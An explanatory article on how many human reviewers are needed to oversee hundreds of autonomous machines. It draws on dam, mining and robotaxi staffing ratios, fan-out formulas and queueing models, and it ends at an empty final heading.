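# How many people does it take to oversee hundreds of autonomous machines on an engineering project?

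## What does it mean for a few people to oversee many machines?

Autonomous machines are vehicles and equipment that sense their surroundings and choose their own movements without a driver aboard. Mining companies use them to haul ore and drill blast holes, transport companies run them as taxis and trucks, and some contractors use them to move earth. People are still responsible for what the machines do, but one person often oversees several from a control room, which may be far from the site. In remote supervision, the supervisor is responsible for machines at a site they see only through data, cameras and messages. A reviewer is anyone who checks, approves or stops the machines' decisions, whatever their job title. The oversight ratio compares the number of people on duty with the number of machines or decisions they are responsible for.

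A ratio of one person to 25 machines is ambiguous because people use the word "oversight" for at least five jobs. Someone who can do one of these jobs for 25 machines may be unable to do another for two.

### Five jobs that share a name

The most hands-on of these jobs is remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes the machine over a data link. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes the vehicle as "fully under remote control". A person can drive only one machine at a time, so the ratio stays at one to one during remote driving. Whether this counts as oversight is debatable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence it, and a person who is steering has no independent system to supervise.

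In remote assistance, the machine drives itself and a person helps when it sends a request. For example, a haul truck stops in front of a rock that its software cannot classify and requests help. A person looks at the camera picture, tells the truck whether it may pass, and turns to something else. Because most machines need no help at any given moment, one person can assist many of them.

Monitoring means watching positions, fault lights and video for signs of trouble. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats it as an activity that precedes or accompanies driving and assistance, not as a separate form of remote operation. That seems reasonable for classifying road vehicles but less so for counting staff, since an hour of watching takes an hour of someone's time whether or not anything happens. The article also reports a category called remote intervention,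 in which a person overrides the automated system to change a vehicle's movement, status or visibility without driving it or advising it.

Engineering work adds two jobs that the terms used for road vehicles hardly cover. One is approving the next step. A hold point is a step that may not begin until a named person has approved it. For example, after the machines have dug a pit and placed the steel, no concrete goes in until an engineer agrees. The other is auditing, in which a person reads the records after the work and looks for wrong decisions. An audit is too late to prevent those decisions, but there may still be time to correct the work, and the findings can be used to change the rules for the next shift.

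Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automation, divided the supervisor's work into five stages: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that monitoring is the weak point of this scheme, because attention drifts and a person who checks every action removes the autonomy that was the reason for using the system. They would shift effort to the time before the work, when people set rules and decide which cases must come back to them, and to inspection afterwards. Their main example is a software agent that handles a researcher's e-mail, and their argument is philosophical and not based on trials. The point about checking every action also applies to heavy equipment, since an excavator that must wait for approval before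 each scoop is in effect remotely controlled, and the waiting slows it down.

### Seconds, hours and days

How much of this work a person can do also depends on how quickly the decisions must be made. A machine decides within seconds, or much less, whether to brake for a worker or how far to swing its arm. The order of work changes over hours: which trench to dig first, which trucks serve which loader, and whether to start a pour before the rain. Engineering judgements take days. Before accepting a foundation, for instance, someone has to conclude from surveys and test results that the ground, steel and concrete will carry the structure.

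Driving research divides decisions into similar levels. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) uses Michon's theory of the driving task, which separates operational decisions such as steering from tactical ones such as overtaking and strategic ones such as going home. The match is loose, since overtaking also takes only seconds, but the lesson about people is the same. A remote reviewer cannot approve a movement before it happens. People influence movement earlier, by setting speed limits and exclusion zones, and the machine must then rely on its own sensors. A person has time to review a change in the order of work if asked before the machines start. There is usually plenty of time to check a foundation, and good reason to use it, because the next stage of work covers what the reviewer needs to see.

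Good decisions on one timescale do not guarantee good decisions on another. Baum and colleagues cite Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of a self-driving car that responds perfectly to every reason to slow down or give way but still fails to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. On a building site, every excavator might avoid every obstacle while the fleet digs in an order that undermines a finished wall, and a reviewer who watched only the movements would not notice the problem.

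Small decisions can also add up to a large one. Suppose a roller leaves each layer of an embankment slightly looser than the last, but always within tolerance. No single pass would justify a reviewer's time, yet the road on top may still settle. Baum and colleagues regard the main difficulty with autonomous systems as the way low-stakes actions can add up to severe harm, in a pattern that may become clear only afterward.

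### When a check is meaningful

Much of the thinking about what a reviewer needs comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and many governments were sympathetic, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one, starting from the claim that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to press a button but lack the information, options or capacity to respond well.

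Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If the engineers decide that nothing may dig within five metres of a gas main, machines that meet this condition do not dig there. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do and be in a position to answer for it.

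These conditions apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, so they are awkward to apply to a single approval. Later work is closer to the level of the individual check, and it fairly directly implies five conditions. The reviewer needs information about the decision, time to consider it, the competence to judge it and the authority to refuse it, and a refusal has to change what happens.

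Information and time are hard to separate, because whether a quick reaction counts as a real decision depends partly on what the person can see. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example of empty control from the weapons literature, a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Sterz and colleagues appear to disagree. In their view, someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and slams the stop button has made a real decision, even in a split second. But that person can see the worker, while a reviewer in a distant control room is often closer to the position of someone who sees only a light.

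Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, count time as part of a person's ability to control a system, so a vehicle that alerts its driver only at the last second reduces the driver's ability to control it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, report from earlier studies that when people supervise remotely, or supervise several objects at once, the time available is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well they take over control, and often matters more than experience.

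Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition of effective oversight because, they argue, it mostly helps a person meet the other conditions. A staffing plan needs to account for it separately. A good truck dispatcher may not be able to judge a foundation, and if only two of twelve reviewers are ground engineers, every question about soil has to wait for one of those two.

People who oversee machines can have the authority to override them on paper but not in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance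 on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes remedies for this sort of failure, including a maximum workload for each shift and the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

Both EDPS documents mainly cover decisions about people, such as whether to grant them benefits or credit. Their conditions still apply to construction because they describe the reviewer's position, which doesn't depend on what the system decides. A construction reviewer also has an advantage, because someone can often measure whether the machine was right.

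Two of Sterz and colleagues' requirements fall outside these five. One is self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal mind wanders. The other is intention, meaning that the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), staff were supposed to validate automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, many passed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. A contractor could produce the same result by judging reviewers on how seldom the machines stand idle.

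A reviewer who lacks these conditions may still be blamed. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes controllers who can no longer steer a system effectively but are still technically in the loop or legally liable for it. To guard against this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. The reviewer's legal duties are a separate matter. But planners can use the rule to judge a staffing plan, because ability includes having enough time, which they can measure.

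### Counting minutes

Attention is the scarce resource in the account of Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. One person may be able to supervise a single autonomous agent in detail, he argues, and cannot do so for hundreds. How much attention a fleet needs depends on how many decisions requiring judgement arrive each hour and how many minutes each one takes. The product of those two numbers has to fit within the minutes that the reviewers have. The oversight ratio contains none of these quantities. (Estimates of fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working effectively, bring in some of them.)

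The worked case is an imaginary engineering project that illustrates this. All its figures are assumptions.

| Assumption in the worked case | Value |
|---|---|
| Machines | 300 |
| Reviewers | 12, all on one ten-hour shift |
| Recorded decisions | 100 per machine per shift, 30,000 in all |
| Time for one judgement | 4 minutes |
| Requests for help | one from each machine every two hours |
| Ceiling on utilisation | 70% |
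| Reviewer-minutes available | 12 × 600 × 0.70 = 5,040 |

Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's time on duty spent on tasks, and 70% is a ceiling from research on operators' workload. A hundred recorded decisions in ten hours is one every six minutes, so the count doesn't include continuous steering and braking.

The same ratio of one reviewer to 25 machines can produce very different workloads. In the worked case, each reviewer has 420 usable minutes per shift. If every machine sent one help request per shift, handling them would take a comfortable 100 minutes. At the assumed rate of one request every two hours, they take 500 minutes, which exceeds the 420 available even before the reviewer approves a foundation or reads a record. At one request every half hour, they would take 2,000 minutes, more than three full shifts.

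The reviewers also don't control how fast items reach them. Richard and colleagues describe a military scenario in which a system reassigns tasks continuously, so the number of items each officer must follow depends on the system's rate of output rather than the capacity of the staff. The officers have the least time to intervene when the tempo is highest. This scenario is also illustrative, but a construction fleet in a sudden storm could easily behave the same way.

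Suppose the project's managers promise that a person will read every recorded decision. Even if the reviewers answered no requests, 5,040 minutes spread over 30,000 decisions would give each decision about ten seconds. That might be long enough to open a record and see which machine it concerns, but not to compare a survey with a drawing. Without that comparison, even a competent reviewer couldn't judge the decision, and would have formal authority to refuse it but no basis for doing so. At four minutes each, the reviewers could check 1,260 decisions in the same 5,040 minutes, or about 4% of the total.

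Whether this is acceptable depends on a question that the weapons debate left open. Asaro and others hold that control requires a person to decide close to the moment of each attack, while Roorda holds that proper planning and procedure beforehand can preserve it. Under the stricter view, reviewing all 30,000 decisions in the worked case for four minutes each would take 120,000 minutes and require 286 reviewers, nearly one for every machine. Few people would ask for that when the decision is where a truck should wait. The stricter view is much more plausible for accepting a foundation, and such decisions are rare enough for twelve people to spend far longer than four minutes on each.

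## How many machines does each person supervise today?

The worked case has one reviewer for every 25 machines. Rio Tinto, a mining company, already has about one controller for every 25 of its driverless haul trucks in Western Australia. The construction projects with published numbers have between three and six machines per person. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has about 43 vehicles for each person on duty. Much of this spread comes from differences in the job, and some comes from workers the ratios don't count.

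### Construction

The best-documented construction case is the Naruse Dam in Akita, northern Japan, where the contractor Kajima has used automated machines on a large scale since 2020. Two Kajima engineers, 出石 and 浜本 (2024), describe the project in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション*. Dump trucks bring in a mixture of cement, sand and gravel, bulldozers spread it, and vibrating rollers compact it in layers. Since the 2023 financial year, three controllers have run 14 of these machines from a room in Odawara, about 400 km away. They work in shifts, and the machines place material day and night.

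That makes 4.7 machines per controller if all three work at once, or 14 if they take turns. The two engineers don't make clear which, but they report that the work takes as many people as it did when the controllers sat at the dam. So moving the control room to Odawara saved Kajima from posting staff to Akita, but it didn't let each person supervise more machines.

A few people can run the site because most decisions are made before a shift starts. Kajima's planners enter the area to fill, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer. Software then splits the job into single movements, groups them into standard cycles and schedules them like factory production. It looks for a good order with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate schedules, scores them on measures such as working time, cost and safety, recombines the better ones and repeats. The search takes about ten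 minutes for a 12-hour plan with about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. Kajima then simulates the plan to check that it is feasible before the machines start.

During the shift, a control program issues each task in the planned order and area. It compares every machine's progress with the schedule and identifies delays and faults. The machines correct small errors themselves, such as a load that landed slightly off its mark. According to Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture's *A4CSEL*, they also stop when their sensors detect a person or an obstacle, and can restart on their own.

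The controllers therefore follow a schedule and deal with departures from it. In the 30-machine plan, each machine has about 50 tasks in 12 hours. If the 14 machines run from Odawara finished tasks at the same rate, each of three controllers would see a task finish about every three minutes, and could at least glance at each one. In the worked case, a reviewer with 25 machines would get a new recorded decision every 14 seconds.

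Irregular work doesn't fit this arrangement. An operator in Odawara trims the slope at the edge of the Naruse dam with a remote-controlled backhoe, running one machine at a time. The count of 14 automated machines doesn't include this backhoe.

In 2023, Kajima used the same control room for an earthworks site north of Sendai, where one person managed six machines. Only two of them, a bulldozer and a roller, ran without drivers. The other four were dump trucks whose drivers could see the ground and react to it, so the ratio for autonomous machines alone was one person to two machines. The Sendai controller worked for an earthmoving firm and had taken a short training course, whereas at Naruse Kajima had used its own staff, who were also developing the system. If this works elsewhere, contractors could find enough controllers, even if each one supervises few machines.

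*Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reports a similarly low ratio on a more recent job, a new runway in Puerto Rico where one operator supervises three rollers. Rolling a runway is among the most repetitive construction tasks, so one might have expected each person to supervise more machines.

Nobody can calculate how many machines each person supervises in the most ambitious of the 2026 deployments. In August, Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company that fits excavators with sensors and software, announced that its machines were digging with empty cabs on customers' sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthworks project in Texas. The company claims that an excavator can carry out complex tasks once a site manager has set the initial plan, and that it stops automatically when a person comes too close. *Bedrock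 Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) also attributes the news to the company. Bedrock tested the machines under human supervision for a year, but its announcement doesn't say how many excavators now work without an operator or how many people watch them. Fleets of different machines that coordinate their own work are still a goal for the company.

### Mines

Mining companies have each person supervise more machines, but the machines do a simpler job. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, Rio Tinto guides more than 360 self-driving trucks from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km from the mines. At one controller for every 25 trucks, the fleet needs about 15 controllers.

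This assumes that the ratio includes only people on duty, not everyone on the payroll, which makes a large difference in a mine that never closes. Rio Tinto has advertised for controllers to work 12-hour shifts for three days and three nights, followed by six days off. Each controller on that roster covers six of the 24 shifts in a 12-day cycle, so each desk needs four people. If the ratio included the whole payroll, only three or four controllers would be on duty at a time, with about 100 trucks each. That is unlikely, because in April 2026 Rio Tinto advertised for a supervisor, on the same pattern of days and nights, to lead a team of up to 20 controllers.

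These controllers rarely need to tell a truck how to drive, because the trucks follow set courses and detect obstacles with lasers and radar. The controllers' job is more like traffic control than checking decisions, since much of it is managing other people and vehicles. Before a BBC reporter's vehicle could enter the autonomous zone at the Greater Nammuldi mine, a controller had to confirm by radio that it was visible on the virtual map the trucks use. Controllers have similar duties at Roy Hill, another iron ore mine in the region, where Hancock Iron Ore wants them to monitor the fleet, manage access to the autonomous zone and coordinate with other departments.

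Even so, one person may not be able to supervise 25 machines comfortably. Robin Burgess-Limerick, a professor at the University of Queensland who has analysed incidents with autonomous mining equipment, told the BBC that controllers' workloads can become overwhelming. Thiess, a mining contractor with a control room at the Lake Vermont mine in Queensland, claims that, roughly, two or three controllers can manage up to 20 machines, or seven to ten each. Its fleet includes drills and dozers as well as haul trucks, which may partly explain the lower ratio.

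A count of controllers also leaves out the crews in the pit. A person in Perth can see that a truck has stopped for a fallen rock, but someone in the pit has to move it. Someone also has to keep the virtual map accurate as the mine grows and the ground changes. Fortescue's *AHS Pit Technician* describes a job that consists largely of surveying the pit, updating the map, adjusting the areas where driverless trucks may operate and acting as the control room's contact in the field. Plans for Roy Hill included more than 200 modified support vehicles to work around the driverless trucks, according to Mining Magazine's *Roy Hill rolls out driverless trucks to create world's largest autonomous mine* (2023).

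Greater Nammuldi has just over 50 self-driving trucks, which would take about two controllers at Rio Tinto's ratio. Around 400 people work on site at any one time, but most of them presumably have little to do with overseeing trucks, so 400 is no better a measure of oversight than two. Early in the programme, however, Rio Tinto manager Mark Eaglesham said that an autonomous pit did not need many fewer people than one with drivers, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto shows off driverless trucks*. PACE Today's older article *The mine of the future is here* puts the Perth centre's staff at over 500, including the schedulers and technical planners whose decisions the controllers carry out.

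Official guidance and company announcements provide little information on how many machines each person supervises. Western Australia's workplace safety regulator has a code of practice for autonomous mining, but it does not apply to remote operations centres (WorkSafe WA, 2025). Companies mostly publish what their trucks achieve. Roy Hill finished converting its 78 trucks to autonomous operation in late 2025 (Evans, *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*). When Hancock and its supplier Epiroc later announced that the trucks had moved 500 million tonnes, The Construction Index reported the distance they had driven but not how many controllers had supervised them.

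The nearest real equivalent to 300 machines on one site is Shengli East No. 2, a coal mine in Inner Mongolia. It has 260 driverless trucks in regular operation, according to the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报's *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026)). They load, drive and unload without drivers and are about as productive as trucks with drivers. All of them connect to one dispatch platform, and a large screen shows each truck's location and condition. The number of people watching the screen is not public. The newspaper reports that the trucks still cope poorly with extreme weather and damaged roads. This matters for staffing because a storm can affect all 260 at once.

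Fleets of this size may soon be common in China. Its open-pit coal mines had 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 and over 4,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*. Rio Tinto's fleet is still the clearest case of a small remote team overseeing hundreds of machines, but its trucks are spread over many mines. The desks in Perth are in clusters, one for each mine or group of mines, so no controller has to follow all 360 trucks.

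### Robotaxis

Waymo's ratio is higher because its staff do not supervise the vehicles continuously. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person.

Not all 3,000 Waymo vehicles are on the road at once. Together they drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. Assuming, for illustration, an average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment. That is about 23 moving vehicles for each person on duty, close to Rio Tinto's figure for trucks. The ratio would be higher at busy times of day.

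Letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 give more detail about the job. His office published them in one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). In Waymo's letter, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explains that in ordinary remote assistance an available person answers a vehicle's request, usually within seconds, then returns to a common pool to wait for the next one. Some requests only require checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The vehicle's software can reject the advice, and it resolves most requests before anyone answers.

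The 70 people are not interchangeable, because Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that type of task. About half the staff are in the Philippines, where signals take slightly longer to arrive, and only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. If several vehicles crashed at the same time, most of the 70 could not handle the collisions.

At Tesla, an operator may drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, and supervises only that vehicle while doing so. Zoox monitors its staff's workload and can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. The last option seems a useful precaution for any fleet, since it adjusts the number of machines to the people available.

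Senator Edward J. Markey also asked how often the staff intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, says that all seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose this. Waymo also withheld its number of operators per vehicle. Markey's main concern is whether the vehicles are as autonomous as the companies claim, but how often staff intervene matters just as much for judging their workload.

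If each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time and Waymo's staff spend at most 70% of their time on tasks, 70 people can answer about 5,900 requests an hour, or one for every four miles the fleet drives. The staff would be at their limit if vehicles requested help that often. If vehicles requested help once every 400 miles, each person would answer less than one request an hour and spend nearly the whole shift waiting. Either workload is possible with 70 people and 3,000 vehicles. Average request rates also don't show surges, when many vehicles request help at once, as they did during a blackout in San Francisco. A law that fixed the number of vehicles per person wouldn't limit each person's workload unless it also took the rate of requests into account.

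May Mobility withholds the figure, arguing that its rate keeps changing and that companies measure it differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo regards the number as a trade secret. It adds that a raw count of requests means little, because its vehicles often send them when they could have carried on without help. That is a fair objection to publishing only the raw count, but a weaker one to publishing how many requests a person answered and how long each took. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it would not be starting from scratch.

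Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its software has become better at getting around obstacles, but the total number of interactions is unknown, so we can't tell how busy its remote staff are.

### What the ratios would mean for 300 machines

The cases are easier to compare side by side. The distances for the two Japanese sites are approximate map distances.

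| Case | People on duty | Machines | Distance | The job | Undisclosed or left out of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naruse Dam | 3, in shifts | 14 | about 400 km | follow a computed schedule, handle exceptions | whether all three work at once; how often they step in |
| Sendai earthworks | 1 | 6, four with drivers | over 300 km | manage a bulldozer, a roller and the trucks supplying them | how often the controller steps in |
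| Puerto Rico runway | 1 | 3 | – | supervise rollers | how often the rollers need the operator |
| Bedrock excavators | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | set the initial plan | both numbers |
| Rio Tinto, Pilbara | about 15 | over 360 | 1,500 km | monitor traffic, control access, handle exceptions | field crews; how often trucks need help |
| Thiess | 2 or 3 | up to 20 | – | manage trucks, drills and dozers | field crews; how often machines need help |
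| Roy Hill | undisclosed | 78 | run from Perth | monitor traffic, control access | number of controllers |
| Shengli East No. 2 | undisclosed | 260 | – | monitor trucks on one platform | number of supervisors |
| Waymo | about 70 | 3,000 | staff in the US and the Philippines | answer requests | request rate; vehicles on the road at once |

The illustrative project would need 100 people at the Puerto Rico ratio and about 65 at Naruse's, if the three controllers there work together. Thiess's rough figure gives 30 to 45. The project would need 12 people at Rio Tinto's ratio and seven at Waymo's.

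Twelve reviewers could therefore plausibly oversee 300 haul trucks driving loops on roads they share only with authorised vehicles. An engineering project, however, has machines that dig, lift and compact on ground that changes every day, and its reviewers also have to approve finished work such as foundations. The construction ratios are a better guide for such a project, although they come from a few small fleets and may rise as contractors gain experience. Rio Tinto's ratio also omits part of its workforce, so a project that copied it would need its own surveyors and field technicians on site in addition to the twelve reviewers.

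## How is the number of machines one person can supervise calculated?

Planners can calculate fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working, from two durations measured on their own machines instead of borrowing a ratio from another industry. In the worked case, the basic formula gives 30 machines per person, so twelve reviewers would be more than enough for 300. Waiting, distrust and fatigue all lower fan-out, and a single event that stops the whole fleet can make the calculated figure meaningless.

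### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long people can leave a machine alone before it needs a person or its work falls below standard. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one machine once it needs attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the two to work out what share of a person's time one robot takes up:

share of time = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

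If one robot takes up a tenth of someone's time, that person can run ten, so fan-out is one divided by this share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the second version, a supervisor deals with one machine and then leaves it to work. Until its neglect time runs out, the supervisor can deal with as many others as the neglect time divided by the interaction time. The "+ 1" is the first machine.

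In the worked case, each machine requests help once every two hours and each request takes four minutes. That leaves 116 minutes of neglect time, so fan-out is 116 ÷ 4 + 1 = 30, and twelve reviewers could supervise 360 machines.

Neglect time depends partly on the lowest effectiveness someone chooses to accept. Olsen and Goodrich describe it with a curve that shows a robot's effectiveness falling as time passes since anyone last attended to it. Neglect time ends when the curve drops below the accepted level. A contractor who tolerates looser compaction will therefore calculate a longer neglect time, and a higher fan-out, for the same roller. The curve also drops sooner when there are more obstacles, so a neglect time measured on an open haul road will be too long for a crowded foundation pit.

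A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the work may also take longer. Extra robots add nothing if they get in each other's way. A robot that runs for hours on one set of instructions may save no time if the instructions take hours to write. A contractor who quotes fan-out should also quote output, such as cubic metres moved per shift.

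Interaction time tends to grow with the fleet. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention next, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing a robot takes longer when there are more of them, and recalling its task does too if their situations are more varied. An interaction time of four minutes, measured in a trial with five machines, could easily become five minutes with 25. The extra minute would lower fan-out to about 24 and the limit for twelve reviewers from 360 machines to about 290, which is too few for the worked case.

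### Time lost before help arrives

The basic formula leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for a person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting. A machine may wait in a queue because its supervisor is busy with another one, or it may wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Their version adds both to the interaction time:

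fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In an experiment to test how much this matters, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions whose plans kept changing. On average, people spent 82 seconds dealing with a drone's problem, while drones spent 35 seconds waiting in a queue and 264 seconds needing attention without anyone noticing. In the busier sessions, people whose software recommended schedule changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention.

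Including waiting time cut Cummings and Mitchell's predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% even for the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough. Applied to the worked case, they would cut fan-out from 30 to between 10 and 19, so twelve reviewers could serve about 120 to 230 machines.

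Construction machines might do better, because a truck that stops and sends a request is harder to overlook than a drone circling in the wrong place. This could eliminate most of the time that problems go unnoticed, though not for a roller that compacts badly and reports nothing.

The corrected formula also counts some minutes twice, which lowers its estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. While one machine waits in a queue, its supervisor is working on another, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

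### How long supervisors think they can wait

Supervisors often attend to machines that don't yet need them. Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by giving simulated robots a goal and letting them run until they reached it or got stuck. The times were consistently longer than when people were in charge. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it to solve small problems.

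Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built this behaviour into the calculation in *Fan-Out Revisited*. Their model replaces neglect time with two quantities, the time a robot can operate without help and the time its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times widens. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, as the new model predicted.

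Suppose the reviewers in the worked case check every machine once an hour, although the machines could run for nearly two hours without attention. If each check takes four minutes, fan-out is 56 ÷ 4 + 1 = 15, and twelve reviewers can handle 180 machines instead of 360. This simple illustration uses the old formula, not Perkins and colleagues' own equation. Teaching reviewers how long each type of machine can run might help more than buying better machines. Too much trust also causes problems, because a reviewer who expects three hours of good work from a machine that can manage only two will leave it stuck, or working badly, for the last hour.

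Supervising machines in groups is another way to raise fan-out. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found across three experiments that large teams need grouping, but that it leaves the operator less able to observe and direct each machine. For example, an operator who sends ten trucks to a new dump with one command instead of ten may not notice that one truck has a flat tyre.

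### Many machines and few repairers

Factory planners faced a similar problem long before there were autonomous vehicles. A workshop has a few repairers and many machines that break down at random. When more machines are broken than there are repairers, some stand idle until a repairer is free. Queueing theorists, who study the mathematics of waiting lines, call this the machine-interference problem. In remote supervision, requests for help correspond to breakdowns, and reviewers to repairers.

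The calculation compares how often different numbers of machines need help. If n machines currently need it, all the others are working and any of them could send the next request. The more reviewers are busy answering, the faster the number comes down again. In the long run, the two effects balance:

chance that n + 1 machines need help ÷ chance that n do = (machines still working × interaction time) ÷ (reviewers busy × neglect time)

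Here "machines still working" is the total minus n, and "reviewers busy" is n + 1 or the number of reviewers, whichever is smaller. Working up from n = 0 gives the chance of every possible queue, and those chances give the average wait. In the standard version of the model, requests are random and independent, and the time each one takes varies widely around the average.

The following table gives the results for twelve reviewers, with the worked case's assumed times of 116 and 4 minutes.

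| Machines | Utilisation with one shared queue | Average wait with one shared queue | Average wait if each reviewer has a separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 | 70% | 11 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 300 | 83% | 43 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 360 | 97% | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |

The gap between the last two columns is large because, with separate groups, one reviewer may have nothing to do while three machines wait for another reviewer. Waymo avoids this with a common pool of assistants. The table is therefore a good argument against giving each of the twelve reviewers 25 machines of their own, even though the oversight ratio would be the same.

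Sharing a queue only works if anyone can answer any request. Suppose a fifth of all requests concern soil, and only two of the twelve reviewers are ground engineers who can answer them. Those requests would keep the two engineers busy for the whole shift and would pile up, while the other ten reviewers were busy 80% of the time.

Waits also depend on how much the tasks vary in length. In the simplest case, where one reviewer handles requests arriving at random from a very large fleet, the average wait is proportional to 1 + C², where C is the standard deviation of the task length divided by its average. If every task takes four minutes, C is zero. If nine tasks in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 31, the average is still four minutes, but the average wait is about six times as long because 1 + C² is about six. Construction requests may well follow this pattern, with many quick questions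 about rocks and an occasional long one about a trench wall. Passing the long ones to a separate reviewer keeps them from delaying the quick ones.

On these figures, 300 machines look manageable, with an average wait of less than a minute. But the model doesn't account for fatigue, and a reviewer who is busy 83% of the time for ten hours may not make good decisions.

### Where the 70% ceiling comes from

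Cummings and Mitchell state that operators perform significantly worse once tasks take up more than 70% of their time. They cite three earlier works in support: a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload by Schmidt, a 1983 book by Rouse on engineering models of how people work with machines, and a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain of how many autonomous vehicles an operator can supervise. Their own experiment does not add support for the 70% figure, because it measured waiting and did not compare operators who were busy for different proportions of their time.

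The ceiling therefore comes mostly from air traffic control and vehicle supervision, and performance on a building site is unlikely to collapse at exactly 71%. Cummings and Mitchell also call utilisation a gross measure because it combines different kinds of interaction. An hour of quick confirmations counts the same as an hour spent on one hard problem, though the two are probably not equally tiring.

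Limiting reviewers to being busy 70% of the time is still a useful rule of thumb. At that limit, each reviewer can serve 21 machines instead of 30, so twelve can serve 252. With 300 machines, they would be busy 83% of the time. Twelve reviewers would be too few even with an 80% limit, which would allow only 288 machines. To stay under 70% with 300 machines, the project would need 15 reviewers on duty.

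Requests would take 500 of each reviewer's 600 minutes, leaving 100 for meals, breaks, handovers, foundation approvals and any reading of records.

### Twelve on duty or twelve on the payroll

All of these figures assume twelve reviewers on duty. Suppose instead that twelve is the whole payroll of a site that never closes.

Twelve people who each work 36 hours a week supply 432 hours. A week has 168 hours, so an average of 2.6 people are on duty at any time. At 21 machines each, they could supervise about 54 machines, less than a fifth of the fleet. In practice the number would be lower, because people take holidays and fall ill.

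Keeping 12 reviewers on duty around the clock would take 56 employees, and keeping 15 would take 70. A project with an oversight ratio of 1 to 25 could therefore have 12 control room employees or 56.

### When every machine requests help at once

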